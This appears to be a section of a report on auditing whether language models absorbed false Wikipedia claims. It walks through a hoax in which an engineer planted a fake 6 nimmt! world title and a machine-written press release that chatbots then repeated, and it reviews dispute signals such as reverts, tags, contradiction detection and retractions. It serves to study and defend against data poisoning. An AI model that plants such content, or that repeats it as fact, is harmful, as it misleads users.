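People introduce many errors into Wikipedia without help from AI. A German newspaper reviewed more than 1,000 German Wikipedia articles in 2025 and found errors or outdated information in 40% of them (Nieberg, 2026, *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?*). An auditor who finds a mistake on a page therefore has little reason to suspect AI or malice unless the edit history contains evidence of them.

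### The false 6 nimmt! champion

A small hoax about the card game 6 nimmt! shows how these steps fit together. On a personal website, the security engineer Ron Stoner describes inventing a world title for the game and getting several chatbots to repeat it. The work took about twenty minutes and cost about $12.

A model answers that Ron Stoner is the 6 nimmt! world champion and won the title in Munich in January 2025. The false claim is that Stoner won the title. The game now has a world championship, although Stoner writes that it has none. Andreas (2026), in *AMIGO Spielefest 2026*, reports that the winner of Amigo's German 6 nimmt! championship goes on to represent Germany at the world championship. A model that only mentions a world championship is therefore not repeating the hoax.

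Suppose the model's training cutoff is December 2025. Stoner says the edit had stood since early 2025, so the revision live in December would include its one paragraph about the championship, with one citation. An auditor who opened only today's page would not find that paragraph, and Wikipedia would seem unrelated to the claim.

Searching backwards through the history leads to a single edit that added both the paragraph and its citation. The cited page already existed by then, so the dates would look normal, unlike in the cases of the toaster and the Berlin street, where the supporting articles could come later than the claim.

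The citation leads to 6nimmt.com, where a press release announces the victory. Stoner had registered the site and used a language model to write the release. A reader, or a chatbot that fetches both pages, finds an encyclopedia and a news announcement that seem to agree, but Stoner produced both and neither has any other source. An auditor can look up the site's registration date. A date shortly before the edit would be suspicious, and so would similar wording on the two pages. However, the registration record may not show the owner's name, and without Stoner's confession an auditor might never have proved that the editor and the owner were the same person.

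The press release described a tournament with players from more than twenty countries. An event of that size should leave records elsewhere, such as announcements of qualifying rounds, a venue and results from the publisher. Amigo's real tournaments leave such records. In February 2024, for example, AMIGO (2024) announced that qualifying rounds would run in games clubs and shops until August, with the German finals in Dietzenbach on 7 and 8 September. If the auditor can't find anything comparable for Munich, the claim depends entirely on the site that Stoner made.

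Someone reacting to Stoner's published confession removed the paragraph within minutes. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple* (2026) is dated 29 April, so the claim had probably stood for more than a year without the ordinary checks removing it. At two snapshots a month, around 28 copies of Wikipedia could contain the paragraph.

The start date is Stoner's claim, but anyone can check it in the public edit history, along with the paragraph's wording and the user account that added it. An auditor should record the revision numbers rather than rely on the story, because later retellings tend to repeat one another.

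### Whether any model learned the title

Stoner asked chatbots who the 6 nimmt! world champion was, and they could retrieve the Wikipedia page and the press release while answering, much as other chatbots found the article about the hot-dog championship. Stoner expects models trained on the page to absorb the claim. That is plausible given how long the claim stood, but the published answers can't show it, because the chatbots could have looked the claim up.

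A further test could. The auditor would first sort models by training cutoff, preferably taking several from the same developer:

| Training cutoff | What the corpus could contain about the title |
|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Nothing |
| Mid-2025 to early April 2026 | The Wikipedia paragraph and the press release |
| After April 2026 | Those two, plus reports that the title was a hoax |

Models in the first group are the control. Those in the last group are less useful because they may have learned Stoner's name from news about the hoax. If a model's output describes the title as invented, the model learned about the title in training, but perhaps from a newspaper rather than Wikipedia.

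The auditor would turn web search off and ask each model, in fresh conversations, who won the 6 nimmt! world championship in 2025. The question should mention neither Stoner nor Munich, since a model may agree with whatever a question suggests. If the model names Stoner, the auditor would ask where and when the final took place. Getting the real results from Amigo beforehand would help the auditor tell right answers from invented ones.

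A model is unlikely to guess this name by chance. If the older models never name Stoner in 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that they would do so less than 1% of the time. If a model from the middle group then repeatedly gives Stoner, Munich and January 2025 unaided, the only reasonable explanation is that its training text contained the claim.

It would be harder to tell whether the model learned the claim from Wikipedia or from 6nimmt.com, because both carried it. A detail that appears in only one of them could identify the source. For example, the press release ends with confetti raining down on a cheering crowd, although a language model might well add confetti to a victory on its own. For an open model, the auditor could search the corpus for "Stoner" near "6 nimmt" and see which page it contains. With a base model, the auditor could also run a completion test on the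 old Wikipedia paragraph.

If no model names Stoner, the paragraph may still have been in every corpus. A model may not learn a name from a few sentences about a card game in an article that its developer might use only once or twice in training. Post-training could also have taught the model to decline questions about obscure champions. The auditor could then ask directly, for example, what title Ron Stoner won in January 2025, and ask the same about ten invented people. If the model connects only Stoner with the card game, that is hard to explain unless the name and the game occurred together in its training text, though it is weaker evidence than the model supplying the name itself.

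## Reverts, warning tags and retractions as signs of a disputed claim

An auditor can read the whole edit history of one suspect page, but with several hundred they need a quicker way to decide which to read first. Dispute signals, the public marks that a text is contested or unreliable, can help, and software can collect most of them. None of them directly shows that a claim is false, so the auditor has to know what each one does show.

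### Reverts and edit wars

Software usually finds reverts by looking for identical text. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from French Wikipedia, counts a revision as a revert if its text exactly matches one of the 15 revisions before it, and counts the revisions in between as reverted. The bell-ringer's edit changing Marrowby's bells from six back to eight would count because it restored the earlier page exactly, but it wouldn't if the bell-ringer had also fixed a comma. Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper (2021), in *Wiki-Reliability*, cite earlier research suggesting that exact matching finds 94% of reverts.

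A revert shows that one editor rejected another's change, but not which of them was right. Many reverts only undo vandalism. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) counted about 1,800 reverts on the Benjamin Franklin page, which they class as uncontroversial, and about 1,300 on "Israel and the apartheid analogy", the subject of a long and bitter dispute.

To separate the two kinds of page, Sumi and colleagues look for mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other. They also give more weight to editors who have worked on the page a lot, because vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits. Their measure of controversy is:

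M = E × Σ min(*N_d*, *N_r*)

- *N_d* is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the page, and *N_r* is the number made by the editor who reverted them.
- The sum covers the pairs of editors who have reverted each other. It leaves out the pair with the highest value, so a quarrel between only two people scores zero.
- *E* is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

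Suppose three regular editors of a page about a food supplement have made 200, 120 and 45 edits to it, and a vandal has made one. The busiest editor has exchanged reverts with each of the others. The smaller numbers in the three pairs are 120, 45 and 1. Leaving out the 120 and counting each remaining pair once gives:

M = 4 × (45 + 1) = 184

The vandal adds only 1 to the sum but also raises *E* from three to four. Without the vandal, M would be 3 × 45 = 135.

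Sumi and colleagues checked the measure by reading random samples of 30 pages at different levels of M:

| M | Pages they judged controversial |
|---|---|
| 50 | 27% |
| 180 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 5,600 | 97% |

The supplement page is therefore about as likely to be controversial as not. They estimated that fewer than 1% of English Wikipedia's 3 million articles in 2009 were controversial. The Marrowby page scores zero because the person who wrote "six" never came back to defend it. M detects disputes between committed editors, and most pranks and honest mistakes don't start one.

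M also describes a whole page, while an auditor is interested in one claim. Editors may fight for years over a businessman's politics and never look at the date of birth. Borra, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2015), in *Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles*, score each link on a page instead. Every time someone deletes or changes words in a sentence, each link in that sentence gets a share of one point:

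*c*(link) = Σ 1/(number of links in the edited sentence)

In their example, one edited sentence contains two links and another contains only the first. The first link scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the second scores 0.5. The program ignores edits that only add text. It also tries to discard vandalism, for instance by skipping edits from unregistered users that someone reverts within 60 seconds. The number of bells isn't a link, so for Marrowby the auditor would do better to use WikiWho's record of when editors removed and restored the word "six".

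### Warning tags, protection and machine scores

Editors can put a warning tag on a page to tell readers and other editors about a problem. Wong and colleagues collected cases in which one revision of an English Wikipedia article added a tag and a later one removed it. The table shows five of the ten tags in their dataset.

| Tag | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unreferenced | The article has no citations | 389,966 |
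| One source | The article cites a single source | 25,085 |
| Disputed | Someone disputes the article's accuracy | 6,946 |
| Contradict | The article contradicts itself | 2,268 |
| Hoax | The article may be a hoax | 1,398 |

The "Unreferenced" tag makes up 82% of the cases across all ten tags, and the last three tags in the table together make up about 2%. An auditor who treated every tag alike would mostly collect pages that lack references.

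The lack of a tag means little, because somebody has to notice a problem before they can tag it. Sumi and colleagues found serious disputes that editors had never tagged, including on the pages about Gdańsk and euthanasia. Untagged problems are also hard to detect with software. Wong and colleagues trained programs to tell a tagged version of an article from the later version without the tag, using features such as the number of links and references. The best result was 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Most articles with the hoax tag had fewer than two external links, but the same is probably true of many legitimate articles, such as those about villages.

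A tag may also disappear before the text reaches a model. When Wong and colleagues converted articles to plain text, they stripped out the templates that produce the warnings. If a developer does the same, the model trains on the disputed sentence without the warning above it.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, now supplies some of these signals to AI developers. According to its *Data Model and Data Dictionary*, the data supplied with each article includes the page's protection status, the number of people watching it, its maintenance tags, the latest editor's record and three machine-generated scores.

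Protection limits who can edit a page. Administrators use it when a page is at particular risk of vandalism, for example because its subject is in the news. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, the page on the 2024 Summer Olympics was protected until 17 August 2024. Protection shows that a page attracts bad edits, but the text may be more reliable while the protection lasts. Protection applies to one language version at a time, so the French page may be open to editing while the English one is protected.

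The revert-risk score estimates how likely other editors are to undo an edit. In the Olympics example, the latest edit scored 0.72, although the editor had made more than 1,600 edits and described this one as an attempt to simplify a cell in the fact box. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so it could be high for a newcomer's true correction and low for an experienced editor's mistake.

The other two scores concern citations. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*, "reference need" measures how much of the text still needs citations, and "reference risk" combines all the references on a page into one figure, partly by estimating how likely links to each website are to stay on Wikipedia. Neither score shows whether a reference supports the sentence it follows.

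Many websites on obscure topics have no reliability rating. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources ranked by reliability, but the English version covers only a few hundred sites, according to Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org*. The WikiSignals.org project offers indicators for more than 70,000 sites, but may still not cover Marrowby's parish website.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says that the signals are not judgements about accuracy or truth. They could still help an audit if developers saved them with each page, because an auditor could then see whether the page carried a warning on the day it entered the corpus.

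### Contradictions between pages

Two pages can disagree without anyone noticing. If Marrowby's page gives six bells and a list of the county's towers gives eight, at least one is probably wrong, even if neither has a warning tag or a revert.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system for finding such conflicts. It takes one short factual statement, searches the rest of Wikipedia for text that might contradict it, and uses a language model to score how likely a contradiction is. A person then decides whether there is a contradiction.

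Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a snapshot dated 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers treat this as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some.

The figure isn't an error rate for Wikipedia, because it leaves out false statements that nothing else on the site contradicts and includes true statements that some other page gets wrong. The reported rates by subject include 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. Even the mathematics rate is above the overall 3.3%, so the subject rates can't be directly comparable with the overall rate, though the ranking of subjects may still be informative.

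The team collected a separate set of contradictions from widely read articles. Of these, 54.7% were conflicts between numbers, and 42% of those conflicts were off by one, often in a date, so a wrong number of bells is a fairly typical case. Such errors are easy to miss when reading one page at a time. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. With no person checking its output, the best system had a ranking score of 75.1%, where 50% is chance.

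CLAIRE is less useful for auditing niche topics because it needs a second statement to compare. If only one Wikipedia page mentions Marrowby's bells, CLAIRE can't find a contradiction. An auditor can widen the search to county registers and local newsletters, but only by hand.

### Retracted papers

A retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, is more specific than any signal on a wiki because it has a date and usually a notice with reasons. The auditor should read the notice, because journals also withdraw papers over plagiarism or authorship disputes, which don't make the findings false.

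Wikipedia articles often cite retracted papers for years without a warning. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The median time until someone removed such a citation or added a warning was 1,344 days, long enough for about 88 copies of Wikipedia at two snapshots a month. In October 2024, 32.9% were still in place without a warning.

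Shi and colleagues counted only warnings in the main text, not the notices that an automated program, RetractionBot, adds to the reference list. Editors tended to fix a citation sooner after RetractionBot had added a notice, and more slowly if other scientists had cited the paper heavily. The median delay ranged by field from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences.

#### What models know about retractions

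In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and their co-authors (2025) collected 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns, and asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

The request was about quality, so the model might have known of some retractions and left them out. A follow-up tested 61 claims from the retracted papers by asking the model ten times whether each was true. The model agreed about two-thirds of the time, including with at least one claim that other research had disproved more than a decade earlier. Some of the 61 claims may be true, so the two-thirds figure isn't an error rate.

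In a newer test, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 of these papers and asked directly whether they had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of them as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 84%, and a DeepSeek R1 model 88%. The prompt told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replies said only that the text didn't mention a retraction, so some of the failures may come from following the instruction too literally.

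All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. When Thelwall gave them the full text of sound papers, only about 0.1% of their usable answers wrongly claimed a retraction. An auditor therefore has good reason to look up any paper that an offline model describes as retracted, but shouldn't rely on the model's explanation, since the explanations were usually wrong. If the model doesn't mention a retraction, that is hardly evidence that there wasn't one.

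The problem also affects models with web access. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. All three models are behind today's best, which may look up retractions more often when they have search.

*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for AI systems that cite research:

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations given as support)

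Retractions are so rare that a system citing the literature broadly could score about 0.998 without checking for them. An auditor will learn more by asking the model about papers retracted before its training cutoff.

### Whether disputes affect a model's answers

If editors keep switching a page between two versions, the corpus may include both through different snapshots and copies. The model might then be less sure of its answer, or harder to correct. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *DYNAMICQA*.

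The researchers used the number of edits to a fact on Wikidata as a proxy for change over time, and reverts on Wikipedia as a proxy for dispute. They didn't search the models' training text. To find disputed facts, they looked through articles on controversial subjects for places where one edit replaced a word and a later edit restored it. They dropped cases involving unregistered users, to exclude vandalism, and cases where the two words meant nearly the same thing. This left 694 questions about disputed facts, compared with 2,495 about changing facts and 2,500 about static ones.

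Three people checked the disputed questions, and their agreement was a modest 0.44 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This suggests that even careful readers find it hard to tell a real dispute from any other revert.

The researchers put each question to three models with 7 billion weights, first on its own and then with a Wikipedia passage. For static and changing facts, they also used versions of the passage with a substitute answer. For disputed facts, they used both sides' versions. The table compares static facts (first number) with disputed ones (second).

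| Model | Semantic entropy without a passage | Kept an answer that conflicted with the passage | Switched to the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.7 → 19.0 | 6.2% → 9.4% | 78.4% → 63.8% |
| Mistral | 11.5 → 12.4 | 5.4% → 6.5% | 70.5% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 → 10.4 | 6.9% → 7.4% | 61.5% → 59.5% |

Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, was higher for disputed facts in two of the three models. The study calculated it from token probabilities, so the values are much larger than those from counting the meanings in ten answers. All three models were somewhat more likely to resist correction on disputed facts, but the differences are too small to diagnose a single claim. A model that still answers "six bells" after reading a page that gives eight could easily be doing so for another reason.

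*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests and added three sizes of Gemma 3. Disputed facts were again harder to correct than static ones. The largest Gemma, with 12 billion weights, switched to the passage's answer for 74.5% of static facts and 60.2% of disputed ones. The entropy results were again mixed, and Dey and colleagues saw no trend.

They also found a weakness in using edit counts as a proxy for change: 1,369 of the 2,495 "changing" facts had only two edits, which may have been corrections or synonyms. Another benchmark, MULAN, selects changing facts by type and finds them easier to update than fixed ones, the opposite of the DynamicQA result. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether supplied text reliably resolves conflicts over changing facts.

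Little other research addresses this question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) names only two notable studies of conflicts within a model's own memory, and DynamicQA is one of them. The Gemma models are also far smaller than today's leading systems, so I wouldn't assume that the same gap exists in them.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 1% of the claims an auditor checks rest on bad text. A signal appears on the pages behind 60% of those claims, and also on the pages behind 10% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, but they are fairly generous to the signal. For 10,000 claims:

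| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad text | 60 | 40 |
| Sound text | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 60 of the 1,050 flagged claims (5.7%) are bad. A flagged claim is almost six times as likely to be bad as a claim picked at random, but an auditor who reported every flagged claim as corrupted would be wrong about 94% of the time.

A second signal with the same rates would raise the figure to 27% if it were independent of the first, but dispute signals are seldom independent. One quarrel can produce a string of reverts, a "disputed" tag and a week of page protection, and the auditor should count them as one piece of evidence.

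CLAIRE's flags did much better, with 23 of 44 (52%) correct. Contradictions are more common than the 1% assumed here, and CLAIRE flagged only about 3% of the facts where people didn't confirm a contradiction. CLAIRE also compares the claim itself with other text, which is more informative than knowing that people argued somewhere on the page.

Signals are more useful once a model has already given a false answer. In the earlier example, 17% of a model's consistent false answers came from false documents. If a signal appeared on the candidate page for 60% of those and for 10% of the hallucinations, a flagged answer would have a 55% chance of being a learned falsehood:

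(0.17 × 0.6) / (0.17 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.1) ≈ 0.55

So it makes sense to question the model first and look for signals afterwards, instead of starting with a list of disputed pages.

### Quiet pages and contested ones

Every sign on a wiki that a claim is disputed depends on someone checking the page. How closely people check varies even among election-related articles, according to figures on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's staff and volunteers track their work. On English Wikipedia, editors reverted 82% of low-quality edits, with a median delay of three minutes. On Hindi Wikipedia, they reverted 69%, with a median delay of two hours. On Marathi Wikipedia, they reverted 64%, but that figure is based on only 36 edits. A page on an obscure subject, such as a village church, will have far fewer people watching it.

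Suppose that on quiet pages a signal appears for only 10% of bad claims and 2% of sound ones. A flagged claim is bad 4.8% of the time, nearly as often as before. But because the signal misses 90 of the 100 bad claims, the rate among unflagged claims is 0.92%, barely below the 1% the auditor started with. A clean record on a quiet page is therefore almost no evidence that the page is right. Some hoaxes have lasted for years unchallenged, and the paragraph about the 6 nimmt! title apparently stood until its author confessed.

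The number of watchers can help the auditor decide how much to trust a clean record. The Olympics page had 527 watchers. On a page with three, the author may be the only person who has read the sentence. A high number is more reassuring, but watchers may still only check for obvious vandalism. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) found that on the pages of American politicians during the 2024 election, editors quickly reverted high-risk edits, but less conspicuous problems could stay for long periods.

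Heavy dispute can be a good sign, because people who disagree check each other's sentences and demand sources. A claim that survives a long argument may have had more scrutiny than anything else on the page. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected citations of retracted papers sooner if the article had presented the paper as controversial from the start. Many arguments aren't about facts. Formisano and colleagues checked a sample of more than 1,700 edits by hand and classed about 1% as overt misinformation, and even those involved biased language more often than factual errors.

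Even if arguments between editors have made a page very reliable today, the model may have learned the rejected version from a snapshot taken while that version was live.
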